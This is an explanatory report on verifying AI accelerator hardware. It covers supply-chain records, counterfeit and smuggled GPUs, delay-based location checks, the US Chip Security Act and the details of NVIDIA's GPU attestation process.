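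Repairs make hardware certificates outdated. GPUs fail often in large clusters, as Meta found when it trained Llama 3. Each time a technician replaces a card, the old certificate no longer matches the hardware, and someone has to issue an update. If updates are late, staff get used to ignoring mismatches, and an attacker's change looks like another late update.

The inventory also depends on what each part reports about itself. A counterfeit card can report the serial number of a genuine one unless the card must prove its identity with a secret key.

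In June 2024, Apple described a more thorough process for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests too large for its customers' phones and laptops. At the factory, Apple lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before it seals the case and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the work. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and a customer's phone will not send data to a server without a valid one.

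If the inspection fails, the server gets no work. But Apple designs these servers and their processors, runs the service and writes the phone's software, so it controls nearly every step. A company that rents NVIDIA accelerators from a cloud provider has no factory images to compare with the machine, and usually no right to open the case. Even in Apple's system, the phone checks only that Apple has issued a certificate, so the user has to trust that Apple and its observer did the inspection properly.

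### What AI documentation leaves out

Hardware bills of materials describe machines without mentioning the models that run on them. The documents that AI developers publish have the opposite gap.

SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for software bills of materials, and both now have sections for AI. The AI section of SPDX 3.0 has fields for a model's type, training information, limitations and energy use, but no dedicated field for the accelerators that trained it. The draft of version 3.1, which AMD uses for its signed data, includes a separate hardware section. CycloneDX is more flexible, so an author can list a model, a device and the device's firmware in one signed file, but can also list only the model. When CISA compared its framework with the two formats in 2023, most of the framework's hardware fields had no direct equivalent in either.

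The G7's cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for AI bills of materials in 2025. It extends the software bill of materials to cover models and datasets. That would help people find out which data went into a model, but it does not require developers to identify the physical machines.

Model cards are short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 without a section on training hardware. A widely used template from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, has fields for the hardware type, hours of use, cloud provider and region, mainly so that readers can estimate carbon emissions. Meta's card for Llama 3.1, for example, lists 39.3 million GPU hours on H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory. Readers can estimate energy use from this information, but they can't tell whether a particular defective H100 was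 used in training.

The European Union's form for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 with a voluntary code of practice, goes into more detail about computation. It covers the amount of computation used in training, how the provider measured it, and the training time, which can be given in days of use of a particular accelerator. It also covers the hardware a customer needs to run the model. It has no fields for serial numbers, firmware versions, custody or the identity of the servers, so a provider that reports 400,000 H100-days tells the regulator the type of chip but not which H100s it used.

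The regulator also has to take the total on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none provides an independent technical way to check the computation that developers report.

A developer can reasonably leave serial numbers and firmware versions out of a public document. Most readers of a model card would have no use for a list of 16,000 serial numbers, and firmware versions might help an attacker choose a target. Neither reason applies to keeping a private record. A developer could store the list privately, publish a hash of it so that any later change could be detected, and show it to an auditor when a question arises.

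### A record for one accelerator

The table shows what such a list could contain for one accelerator in a training run. The accelerator, companies and values are invented. In this example, the accelerator's maker signs manufacturing data as AMD does, the server maker issues a platform certificate, and the accelerator can sign a report of its own identity and firmware.

| Field | Example entry | Backing |
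|---|---|---|
| Chip type | X200 PCIe, 80 GB | Signed by the device |
| Serial number | 1654-0932 | Signed by the device |
| Lot, wafer and die position | Lot K27, wafer 11, column 14, row 6 | Signed by a company (chip maker) |
| Fabrication site | Foundry A, Fab 3, Taiwan | Signed by a company (chip maker) |
| Assembly-and-test site | Company B, Malaysia | Signed by a company (chip maker) |
| Firmware as shipped | Version 4.1, SHA-256 hash 9f3c…a1 | Signed by a company (chip maker) |
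| Original server | Server S-208, slot 5 | Signed by a company (server maker) |
| Shipment to server maker | 12 August 2025 | Merely stated |
| Sale to distributor | 2 October 2025 | Merely stated |
| Delivery to data centre | 20 October 2025 | Merely stated |
| Move to another server after a repair | 14 January 2026, server S-311, slot 2 | Merely stated |
| Firmware at start of run | Version 4.3, SHA-256 hash 27be…0d | Signed by the device |
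| Location during run | Johor, Malaysia | Merely stated |
| Dates of use | 3 March to 28 April 2026 | Merely stated |

The device can attest to only three of the fourteen entries, and one of those is out of date as soon as someone updates the firmware. If the operator installs version 4.4 on 1 April, a record with a single report from 3 March will list the wrong firmware for the last four weeks of the run. The operator would need a new report after each restart.

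The signed manufacturing entries are only as reliable as the company that signed them. The chip maker's signature on "Company B, Malaysia" proves that the maker wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the work took place there. The maker probably got that information from Company B, which could have passed the job to a subcontractor without telling anyone.

The sender and receiver of each shipment could also sign its custody entry, so that neither could later deny the transfer or change its date. This would help settle disputes and show an investigator where the trail stopped. But a distributor and a false customer could still sign for a delivery that never happened.

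Cloud billing records are often the best current source for the dates of use. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record the type of accelerator, the hours of use, the power drawn and the network traffic, because they need these data to charge customers and detect fraud. The provider has less reason than the model's developer to misstate them. But each provider's records cover only its own services, and a company that trains on its own machines has no outside provider to bill it. Billing records also show only that someone rented an accelerator, not which model it trained. Establishing that would require signed records of the training run itself.

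### Counterfeit accelerators

Makers' records can expose crude counterfeits. If a seller invents a serial number, a search of the maker's database finds nothing. But if a counterfeiter copies the number of a real chip, the search returns a genuine record with a valid signature. This confirms that the maker once made a chip with that number, but not that the buyer has that chip. The maker might notice the copy if two customers in different countries both look up the same number.

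Used hardware sold as new is harder to detect. The chip is genuine and its manufacturing record is correct, but the chip may have spent three years at high temperature in someone else's data centre. Only a record of custody and use would reveal this, and the seller is the one most likely to hold it.

Onur Aksoy's case shows how such a business can work, although it involved Cisco network equipment, not accelerators. Aksoy used at least 19 companies to import old or low-grade devices that suppliers in China had modified to look like newer, more expensive models. The devices came with counterfeit labels, boxes and documents. Hospitals, schools and the US military bought some of them. A US court sentenced Aksoy to six and a half years in prison in 2024. The paperwork looked right, so checking it would have been enough only if the buyer compared it with data directly from Cisco.

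Diamond and colleagues give a fictional example of the same problem. A company in a hurry buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. The servers run 25% slower than the old ones and send traffic to foreign addresses that the company doesn't recognise. They turn out to contain counterfeit parts and malware, as does some of the reseller's other stock.

The guide then compares ways to reduce the risk. Stricter requirements for provenance information raise costs by 20% and cut the impact by 20%, while choosing another supplier raises costs by 40% and cuts the impact by 80%. The company does both. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but they suggest that even people who design provenance systems expect more protection from choosing suppliers carefully than from stricter provenance requirements.

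### Smuggled accelerators

Smuggling poses a different problem for records, because the hardware is usually genuine. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by lying about the customer or the destination. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that workers at American warehouses had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan.

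In a larger case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of American reporting. Prosecutors alleged that the accused had set out dummy servers for auditors to inspect while the real ones were elsewhere.

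In both cases the manufacturing records could have been perfect. A record of sale would still help afterwards, because police who find an accelerator in Shenzhen and read its serial number from the chip can look up the first buyer and start asking questions there. However, somebody has to find the accelerator first. Ansari observes that export controls assume someone can verify the end user and detect diversion through third countries, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

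Inspectors could look for missing chips instead. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes proposals to follow a random sample of accelerators from factory to destruction, with inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction f of a large stock is missing and inspectors ask to see n chips at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is

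1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one missing chip. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks would work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. The calculation assumes that inspectors choose which serial numbers to check and can tell a real accelerator from a dummy. If they read the numbers from stickers, an operator could move the stickers between chips, so it would be safer to switch the machine on and have the chip sign a newly generated number. Ruiloba Portilla notes that it's hard to bring existing chips into such a system because nobody has tracked them since they left the factory.

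### Measuring distance by delay

A location check is meant to show where a chip is without sending an inspector. It relies on the limit that no signal can travel faster than light. In ordinary optical fibre, signals travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

A reference server at a known place sends the accelerator an unpredictable number. The accelerator signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the total time T. If signing takes a time p and signals travel at speed v, the distance d to the accelerator can be no more than

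d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

The operator says the accelerator in the table is in Johor, about 30 kilometres from a reference server in Singapore. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the whole exchange takes 7, the signal spent 2 milliseconds travelling, and the accelerator is at most 200 × 2 / 2 = 200 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back, and a reply would take at least 31 milliseconds with signing.

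Now suppose the exchange takes 35 milliseconds. The limit becomes 3,000 kilometres, so the chip could be in Shenzhen or in a Johor data centre with a slow connection. An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so the check can prove that a chip is near a reference server but not that it is far away. A regulator would need reference servers close to the data centres it has approved, and would have to investigate slow replies.

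The safe choice for p, the signing time, is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign. If the regulator assumes 5 milliseconds but the chip can sign in 2, the chip could be up to 300 kilometres further away than the calculated limit. The safe choice for v is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because radio links and some newer fibres come close to it. At that speed, the first limit in the example grows from 200 to 300 kilometres, which still easily rules out Shenzhen.

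The signature ties the measurement to the accelerator. Without it, a cheap computer in Johor could respond on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The signature means the number has to reach the chip and come back, unless the owner has managed to extract the chip's secret key and copy it to the computer in Johor.

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software for data-centre owners. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with NVIDIA's servers. Customers choose whether to install it, so an honest owner could use it to show where its accelerators are, but a smuggler would leave it off. NVIDIA said that its chips had no tracking hardware or remote off switch.

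A location check also does not show who is using the chip. An accelerator in an approved data centre in Johor will pass even if a company in China is renting it over the internet. A regulator would need the cloud provider's customer records to find that out.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of check. House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's summary, that version would have set a 180-day deadline for adding location verification to exported chips. It would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's current location and end user, similar to the custody entries in the table.

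In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose the mechanism, and CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, names on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. CBO expects the cost to private companies to stay below the legal threshold for a major mandate.

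These options would produce very different evidence. A legal attestation here is a company's own declaration, so it would add a signature to an entry that the operator only states today. An audit would add an outside witness. Of the options CBO lists, only a location tracker could involve the chip itself, and only if the chip signs its replies. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The alleged use of dummy servers makes this objection serious.

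The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

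Foster is probably right about the basic technique, since NVIDIA's own software already measures delay. The association has a better point about testing, because an optional service for cooperative customers provides little evidence of how a compulsory check would perform against owners trying to defeat it. Supporters have commercial interests too. Sputnik reports that the companies GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill and acknowledged that they develop location technology and would benefit.

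Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, proposed adding chip security to the annual defence bill in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have the Commerce Department first assess which mechanisms could work. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott's approval as the last that the measures needed. By 8 December the House's text included all three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), and Congress was on track to pass it within days.

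## The case for having the device prove its identity and firmware

A counterfeiter can copy a genuine accelerator's serial number onto a fake, and the maker's database will then return a valid record for the wrong card. Chip makers and the Trusted Computing Group instead favour evidence that starts with a secret key in the chip. A buyer sends the chip an unpredictable number and checks the signature it makes with that key. A fake card fails this check because the counterfeiter could not copy the key from the genuine chip.

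The chip can also sign measurements of its firmware. The device can produce a new report after every update and repair, while a delivery note describes the machine only on the day someone wrote it. Software can collect these reports from thousands of machines, but nobody could check a large data centre's paperwork after every change. NVIDIA advertises its attestation services for anything "from a single GPU to a global fleet".

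NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware that does this work secret. The fullest outside account is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which covers the H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The team could only make informed guesses about the steps that happen entirely inside the chip.

### How a Hopper GPU starts

NVIDIA developed its GPU attestation for confidential computing, which runs work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. On an H100 server, the customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host processor encrypts. The customer checks the GPU before sending it any sensitive data. This arrangement assumes that the operator may be hostile and try to install malicious firmware on the GPU.

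The first defence is secure boot. Several small processors start one after another, and NVIDIA has to have signed the firmware for each:

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its own permanent code checks its firmware. Some boards also have a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which checks the same firmware independently.
2. The driver gives the Foundation Security Processor the memory address of a short program called the First Mutable Code, along with the program's hash and signature. If the signature is valid, the program starts on the GPU System Processor.
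3. The First Mutable Code copies the main firmware for the GPU System Processor into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
4. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, the processor that does much of the security work. Nobody outside NVIDIA has seen how, but Gu and colleagues think it probably checks another signature.

"Mutable" means that NVIDIA can replace the code with an update. On the GPU System Processor, only permanent startup code runs before the mutable code. In the driver code for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, Gu and colleagues found signs that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor, which reverses the earlier order.

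Secure boot blocks unsigned firmware, but it gives a remote customer no evidence of which signed version is running. To provide that evidence, the GPU needs a key to sign a report of its firmware version.

### From a fused secret to an attestation key

The factory burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses, which can be set only once. According to NVIDIA's patents, a processor called SEC2 produces the attestation reports, but in a 2023 talk, NVIDIA's engineers said the Foundation Security Processor does. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which account is right, but it makes little difference to a customer, who has to trust both processors anyway.

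The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key, not the identity key. It derives the attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware and security fuses. The same idea underlies the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), the Trusted Computing Group's standard for small devices.

In DICE, the chip's permanent code reads a secret U that is unique to that chip. It hashes the first replaceable program, giving m₁, and calculates

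C₁ = H(U || m₁)

The permanent code then locks U until the next reset and passes C₁ to the program, which generates its keys from C₁. The first program can do the same for a second, with C₂ = H(C₁ || m₂), and so on. Real devices use a keyed hash or a similar function instead of the plain H, but a change to any program in the sequence still changes the keys that come after it.

This helps a device recover from a break-in. Suppose an attacker exploits a security flaw in the first program and steals C₁. The maker fixes the flaw, and the new version has a different hash, m₁′. The chip now calculates H(U || m₁′), which the attacker can't do without U. An ordinary update therefore gives the chip new keys without a return to the factory.

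The stolen key still works with its old certificate, so verifiers have to refuse the old firmware version. They can do this only if the certificate shows which firmware the key belongs to. The certificates of NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, show this. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one certificate includes a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable code, and the next includes a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The BlueField-3 follows a draft of the standard and stores these hashes under an identifier that the Trusted Computing Group has reserved for another type of data, so software that follows the group's registry strictly could misread them.

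### Five certificates and a revocation check

A chain of five certificates connects the H100's attestation key to NVIDIA. The GPU's identity key signs the Attestation Certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key. NVIDIA's provisioning office signs the Device Identity Certificate for the identity key. The other three certificates in the chain are the Provisioner, Model and Root Certificates.

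The first two certificates come from the GPU and the other three from the driver. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own.

The signatures on a key's certificates remain valid even if NVIDIA later learns that the key has leaked. The verifier therefore checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked a certificate. This check uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which web browsers have also used.

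An attacker who controls the network could replay an old "good" response from this service. The verifier can prevent this by including an optional nonce in its request. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns off both the nonce and the check of the service's signature. That's fine for testing a connection, but a real verifier that used the same command would accept a forged response.

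### Requesting the measurements

The verifier and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. In SPDM, a requester sends messages to a responder in the device, which replies. The two first agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms. The requester can then fetch the device's certificates, request signed measurements with a nonce, and set up shared keys to encrypt later messages.

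On the H100, the driver contains the SPDM requester and the GPU System Processor contains the responder. SPDM also works over other connections. In some NVIDIA systems, the management controller sends SPDM requests to separate security chips, which measure the management controller's firmware, the host processor's startup firmware and the switch chips. The management controller could withhold a bad report about itself, but it could not forge a good one, because the security chip holds the signing key.

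The H100 responds with a report of 64 measurement records. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also lists the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

### The list of approved values

NVIDIA publishes signed files of reference values, called Reference Integrity Manifests, for each driver and VBIOS version. The verifier downloads the two that match the report, checks their signatures and compares their values with the records in the report. The two manifests should cover different records, and the check fails if both have a value for the same one.

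A customer with equipment from several makers would like one format for all of these lists. The Internet Engineering Task Force is developing one, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM). Each entry in a CoRIM file links a product to the measurements it should report. NVIDIA lists five measurements for its ConnectX-7 network card: a version number for the format and a hash for each of the four stages of the card's firmware startup.

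A page on the IETF's wiki works through one of these files, for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082. In April 2025 the ConnectX-7 was the only product in NVIDIA's manifest service that used CoRIM. The GPUs and switches used an older format, SWID. The ConnectX-7 file names NVIDIA as the vendor but doesn't identify the product where CoRIM software would look for it. A program has to work out the product from the file name, which undermines the purpose of a common format.

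The lists don't necessarily cover everything a device measures. In NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the table for the newer ConnectX-9 shows whether each measurement is in the CoRIM file. NVIDIA says it includes only measurements that affect the device's security. This seems reasonable, but NVIDIA decides which measurements qualify.

### One verification from start to finish

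Suppose a hospital wants to run a model on patient records and rents an H100 from a cloud company. The hospital's verifier runs inside its confidential virtual machine and does the following:

1. It fetches the five certificates, substitutes its own copy of the root, checks the signatures and asks NVIDIA's service whether any of the certificates has been withdrawn.
2. It generates a random 32-byte nonce and requests a report.
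3. It checks that the report contains the same nonce and that the attestation key signed it.
4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the two manifests, and checks their signatures and certificates.
5. It compares the measurements in the report with the approved values.

If everything matches, the hospital can put the GPU into its "ready" state and send it the records. NVIDIA warns that the GPU does not become ready automatically after passing the check, so the hospital's engineers have to write a script that gives a separate command to make it ready only if the check succeeds.

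The hospital could also send the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which makes the same comparison and returns a signed result that the hospital can show to others. This is less work, but NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses the service. Checking the report locally avoids sending it to NVIDIA, but the verifier normally still has to contact NVIDIA for the manifests and the revocation check, so a data centre with no internet connection can't run the local check in its usual form.

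Intel (2026) shows a successful attestation result for a Blackwell B200. The measurement comparison is marked "success", secure boot is on and the debugging functions are off. The driver version is 590.48.01 and the VBIOS version is 97.00.D9.00.35. The certificates for the reference manifests expire in late 2027, but the GPU's own certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. In practice, the GPU's identity never expires, and NVIDIA can end it only by revoking a certificate.

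A customer can still reject a machine that passes the verifier's checks. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a user posted a log in which an H100 passed with the message "GPU is in expected state". The user's next command, which compared the result with a policy, failed with an "Invalid token" error.

### What a failure looks like

Suppose someone has changed the hospital's GPU so that one of its measurements differs from the approved value. The certificates and the signature are still valid, but the comparison fails. The older Python version of NVIDIA's verifier returns error 41 with the numbers of the records that differ. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives two innocent explanations: an unsupported firmware or driver version, and a GPU started in developer mode. If neither applies, NVIDIA advises users to stop using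 the system and find a replacement that passes.

A mismatch can also come from a repair. Some Hopper GPUs have faulty memory channels, which NVIDIA's diagnostic process can switch off permanently by burning fuses, so that the owner doesn't have to send the card back. The GPU measures these fuses, so a repaired card no longer matches the old reference values. NVIDIA lists five driver versions with which such cards may fail attestation, and recommends version 550.127.05 or later. It also suggests that owners show the notice to their security teams to confirm there has been no break-in.

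That advice carries some risk because the error message for a repaired card is the same kind that altered firmware would cause, and staff who have seen several harmless failures may dismiss a real one. It would be safer to upgrade the driver and rerun the check before using the GPU, because altered firmware would probably still fail it.

If a certificate has been revoked, NVIDIA's remote service returns error 5002, "CERTIFICATE_STATUS_REVOKED", and no other information about the GPU. The measurements may be correct, but NVIDIA no longer vouches for the key that signed them. If the revoked certificate belongs to the GPU, the hospital needs another GPU. If it belongs to a reference manifest, the hardware may be fine, and the hospital can switch to a driver or VBIOS version that NVIDIA still approves.

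NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, a milder form of revocation. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the fields in a verification result, includes a separate warning for this case. A customer therefore has to decide in advance whether to keep using a GPU whose firmware approval NVIDIA has suspended.

A stale nonce usually means the report is old. If the cloud company replayed a good report from before it altered the firmware, the other checks would pass, but the remote service would return error 4010, "NONCE_NOT_MATCHING". Software can also mix up two requests by accident, so NVIDIA recommends trying again, perhaps with another driver version, and reporting the problem if it continues. The second attempt will pass if the mismatch was an accident, but a machine with altered firmware can't produce a good report for the new nonce.

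### What a pass proves

If every check succeeds, the hospital has good evidence that:

- the signing key belongs to a GPU that NVIDIA certified and has not revoked;
- the GPU signed the report after the hospital requested it;
- the measured firmware and settings match the values that NVIDIA approved for those versions.

This assumes that nobody has extracted the GPU's keys, which an owner with physical access to the machine might try to do.

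This is much better evidence of the chip's identity and firmware than an invoice or an unsigned parts list. Nobody along the supply chain can forge it merely by lying, and the hospital can repeat the test whenever it likes. But it covers only one component at one moment, and approved firmware isn't necessarily secure. Gu and colleagues point out that secure boot can establish that firmware is authentic but not that it is free of vulnerabilities.

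For example, NVIDIA might release a VBIOS version in January and discover a serious flaw in it in June. GPUs with that version would keep passing verification until NVIDIA revoked or suspended its manifest. A customer can reject them sooner by setting minimum driver and VBIOS versions, since the verification result includes both. The customer would need to follow NVIDIA's security notices and update the minimums whenever a new flaw appears.

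The owner of a machine might deliberately reinstall an old, flawed version of its firmware. NVIDIA limits this to some extent. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that NVIDIA does not support downgrading Hopper baseboard firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier for confidential-computing customers. Any later version that proves flawed needs its own barrier.

### The driver is not in the GPU's report

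The "driver" measurements in NVIDIA's manifests are easy to misunderstand. A developer on NVIDIA's forum assumed that they were hashes of the kernel driver, the part of the operating system that controls the GPU. While working on something else, this developer compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver, and was surprised when the GPU still passed attestation. The thread is called *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

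The measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver itself runs on the host processor, and a reply in the thread confirms that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly".

This omission is serious for the hospital because the driver negotiates the keys that encrypt data on its way to the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys or send altered weights to a genuine GPU. The GPU would still pass every check because nothing on it has changed.

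The host processor has to provide the missing evidence. Intel and AMD processors can sign measurements of a confidential virtual machine, which contains the driver. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes how this works on Intel processors. One register holds the measurement of the virtual machine's initial firmware, and others hold measurements of the rest of the startup sequence. Customers can add measurements of their own programs to one of these registers.

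The driver is a file on the virtual machine's disk, so the startup measurements don't necessarily include it. The developer in the forum thread suggested two Linux features that could fix this. IMA measures files as the system loads them. dm-verity checks each disk block the system reads against a tree of hashes, so a single measured value at the top of the tree can cover the whole disk. NVIDIA's manifests can't provide reference values for a disk the hospital built, so the hospital has to calculate and maintain its own.

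Intel offers a service that checks the processor and GPU together. It verifies the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and returns one signed result. Intel recommends this combined check and warns that checking the GPU alone doesn't provide a complete confidential-computing solution. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

The combined check still depends heavily on NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result. If NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel has an optional local verifier that avoids the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, but that verifier still uses NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data. Moving the comparison to another company makes it harder for NVIDIA to misreport a result, but NVIDIA still decides which firmware passes.

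Two valid reports also don't prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. An attacker might answer a request for one GPU with a report from another. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, listed such relay and substitution attacks among the field's open problems in the summary of a June 2026 conference talk. NVIDIA's results can already include identifiers for a GPU's connections to its switches. As a partial remedy, a verifier could compare these with the server's expected layout.

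### Attestation without confidential computing

Confidential computing requires a particular setup on the host, and many operators run their GPUs without it. Until recently, they couldn't use NVIDIA's attestation tools. Version 1.0.0 of NVIDIA's current attestation software, from January 2026, required a GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine. Version 1.1.1 followed in February, and its documentation also describes general attestation for GPUs outside confidential-computing mode.

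This works on newer GPUs but apparently not on Hopper. The Corelib library can collect reports directly from the GPU's firmware over SPDM, but NVIDIA lists only Blackwell as supported. Fleet Intelligence, a free NVIDIA service for monitoring data-centre GPUs, checks integrity daily or on demand. It can monitor Hopper GPUs, but NVIDIA limits its attestation to Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The service therefore offers no equivalent check for a large cluster of Hopper-based H100s in ordinary mode.

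Outside confidential-computing mode, attestation can still help an owner find outdated firmware or a counterfeit card. It is less useful to a customer who doesn't trust the operator. The operator can't forge the GPU's signature, but the protected area that would keep the operator from the customer's data and weights is switched off. An operator could pass the check and then alter the model in GPU memory, as Stealthium's researchers did with a Python module.

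A daily check also leaves long gaps. If someone installs altered firmware just after one check and restores the approved version before the next, both reports may look normal. An unannounced check on demand would make this harder to time.

### Which hardware supports it

By late 2026, NVIDIA had documented attestation for much of an AI server, but other makers had published less. The table shows what a customer can get from each kind of hardware.

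| Hardware | Signed device evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | Identity, firmware and settings | Confidential-computing mode only |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | The same, in either mode | Host needs a separate check |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin systems | GPU attestation, with protection across a rack | Many parts to check as one system |
| NVIDIA network cards and switches | Identity and firmware on recent models | Formats and coverage vary |
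| AMD Instinct MI350 and MI455X | AMD advertises device attestation | Less public detail |
| Google TPUs | Google uses attestation in its own AI service | No apparent public procedure for customers |
| Amazon Trainium | Signed measurements of the server's software | No measurement of the chip's firmware |
| Huawei Ascend | Research prototype | Commercial availability unclear |

In the 580 series of its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA declared the Blackwell B200 ready for general use with one GPU for each confidential virtual machine. This was a problem for large models, which often need several GPUs. By June 2026, Intel's service could check several H100s or B200s together, but this doesn't by itself protect the traffic between them. Gu and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hopper GPUs would send data to one another unencrypted even with multi-GPU support, and that NVIDIA planned to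 add encryption with Blackwell.

Vera Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. The NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between them. A customer needs valid reports from dozens of GPUs, processors and switches, plus evidence that these devices all belong to the same rack. Nertney and Gilson say NVIDIA is still working on this challenge with the rest of the industry, and they also mention inconsistent implementations and a lack of standards for attestation policies.

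Among network equipment, NVIDIA lists SPDM attestation for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards, the BlueField-3, and the switch chip for sixth-generation NVLink, which connects its GPUs. The DGX B300 has eight ConnectX-8 cards and two BlueField-3s. An older switch chip, the LS10, can also attest. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announced software that collects reports from the LS10 and from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Confident Security, which sells private AI services, verifies the reports with NVIDIA's remote service.

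These reports would help against some of the attacks Eclypsium warns about. If an attacker left altered firmware on a BlueField-3, the firmware's hash would no longer match the manifest. But an attacker who had stolen an administrator's password could misuse the card without changing its firmware, and the card would still pass the check.

AMD says that its Instinct MI350 accelerators have secure boot and use DICE for identity and attestation. It advertises device-level attestation and encryption of memory and connections for Helios, its rack system with the newer MI455X. These claims come from marketing brochures, which establish that AMD offers these features but don't let a customer judge what the attestation reports measure or where the reference values come from.

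Google designs its TPUs, runs the data centres and writes the software. In November 2025 it introduced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs and has the servers attest to one another before they exchange data. This protects people who use Google's own AI features, but a company renting a TPU seems to have no public procedure for getting a signed report from the chip and comparing it with published values.

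In September 2025, Amazon introduced attestation for rented servers, including those with AI chips such as its own Trainium. A virtual TPM signs measurements of the software image the server booted from, and the customer can withhold a decryption key if the measurements don't match the expected values. The measurements cover the operating system and the driver, which NVIDIA's GPU report leaves out, but they don't cover the firmware inside the Trainium chip, so the customer has to rely on Amazon for that.

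In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a design that would protect data and models on an Ascend accelerator without trusting the host computer. The design includes attestation of the task the accelerator runs, and the researchers tested a prototype with Llama models. It is not clear from Huawei's public material whether the company has put the design into the Ascend servers it sells.

These differences matter most for a company that uses several kinds of chip. If a regulator required a signed firmware report from every accelerator that served Claude, Anthropic could follow a published procedure for the newer NVIDIA GPUs but would probably need new evidence from Google and Amazon for the rest.

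## The case for checking the computation instead of the device

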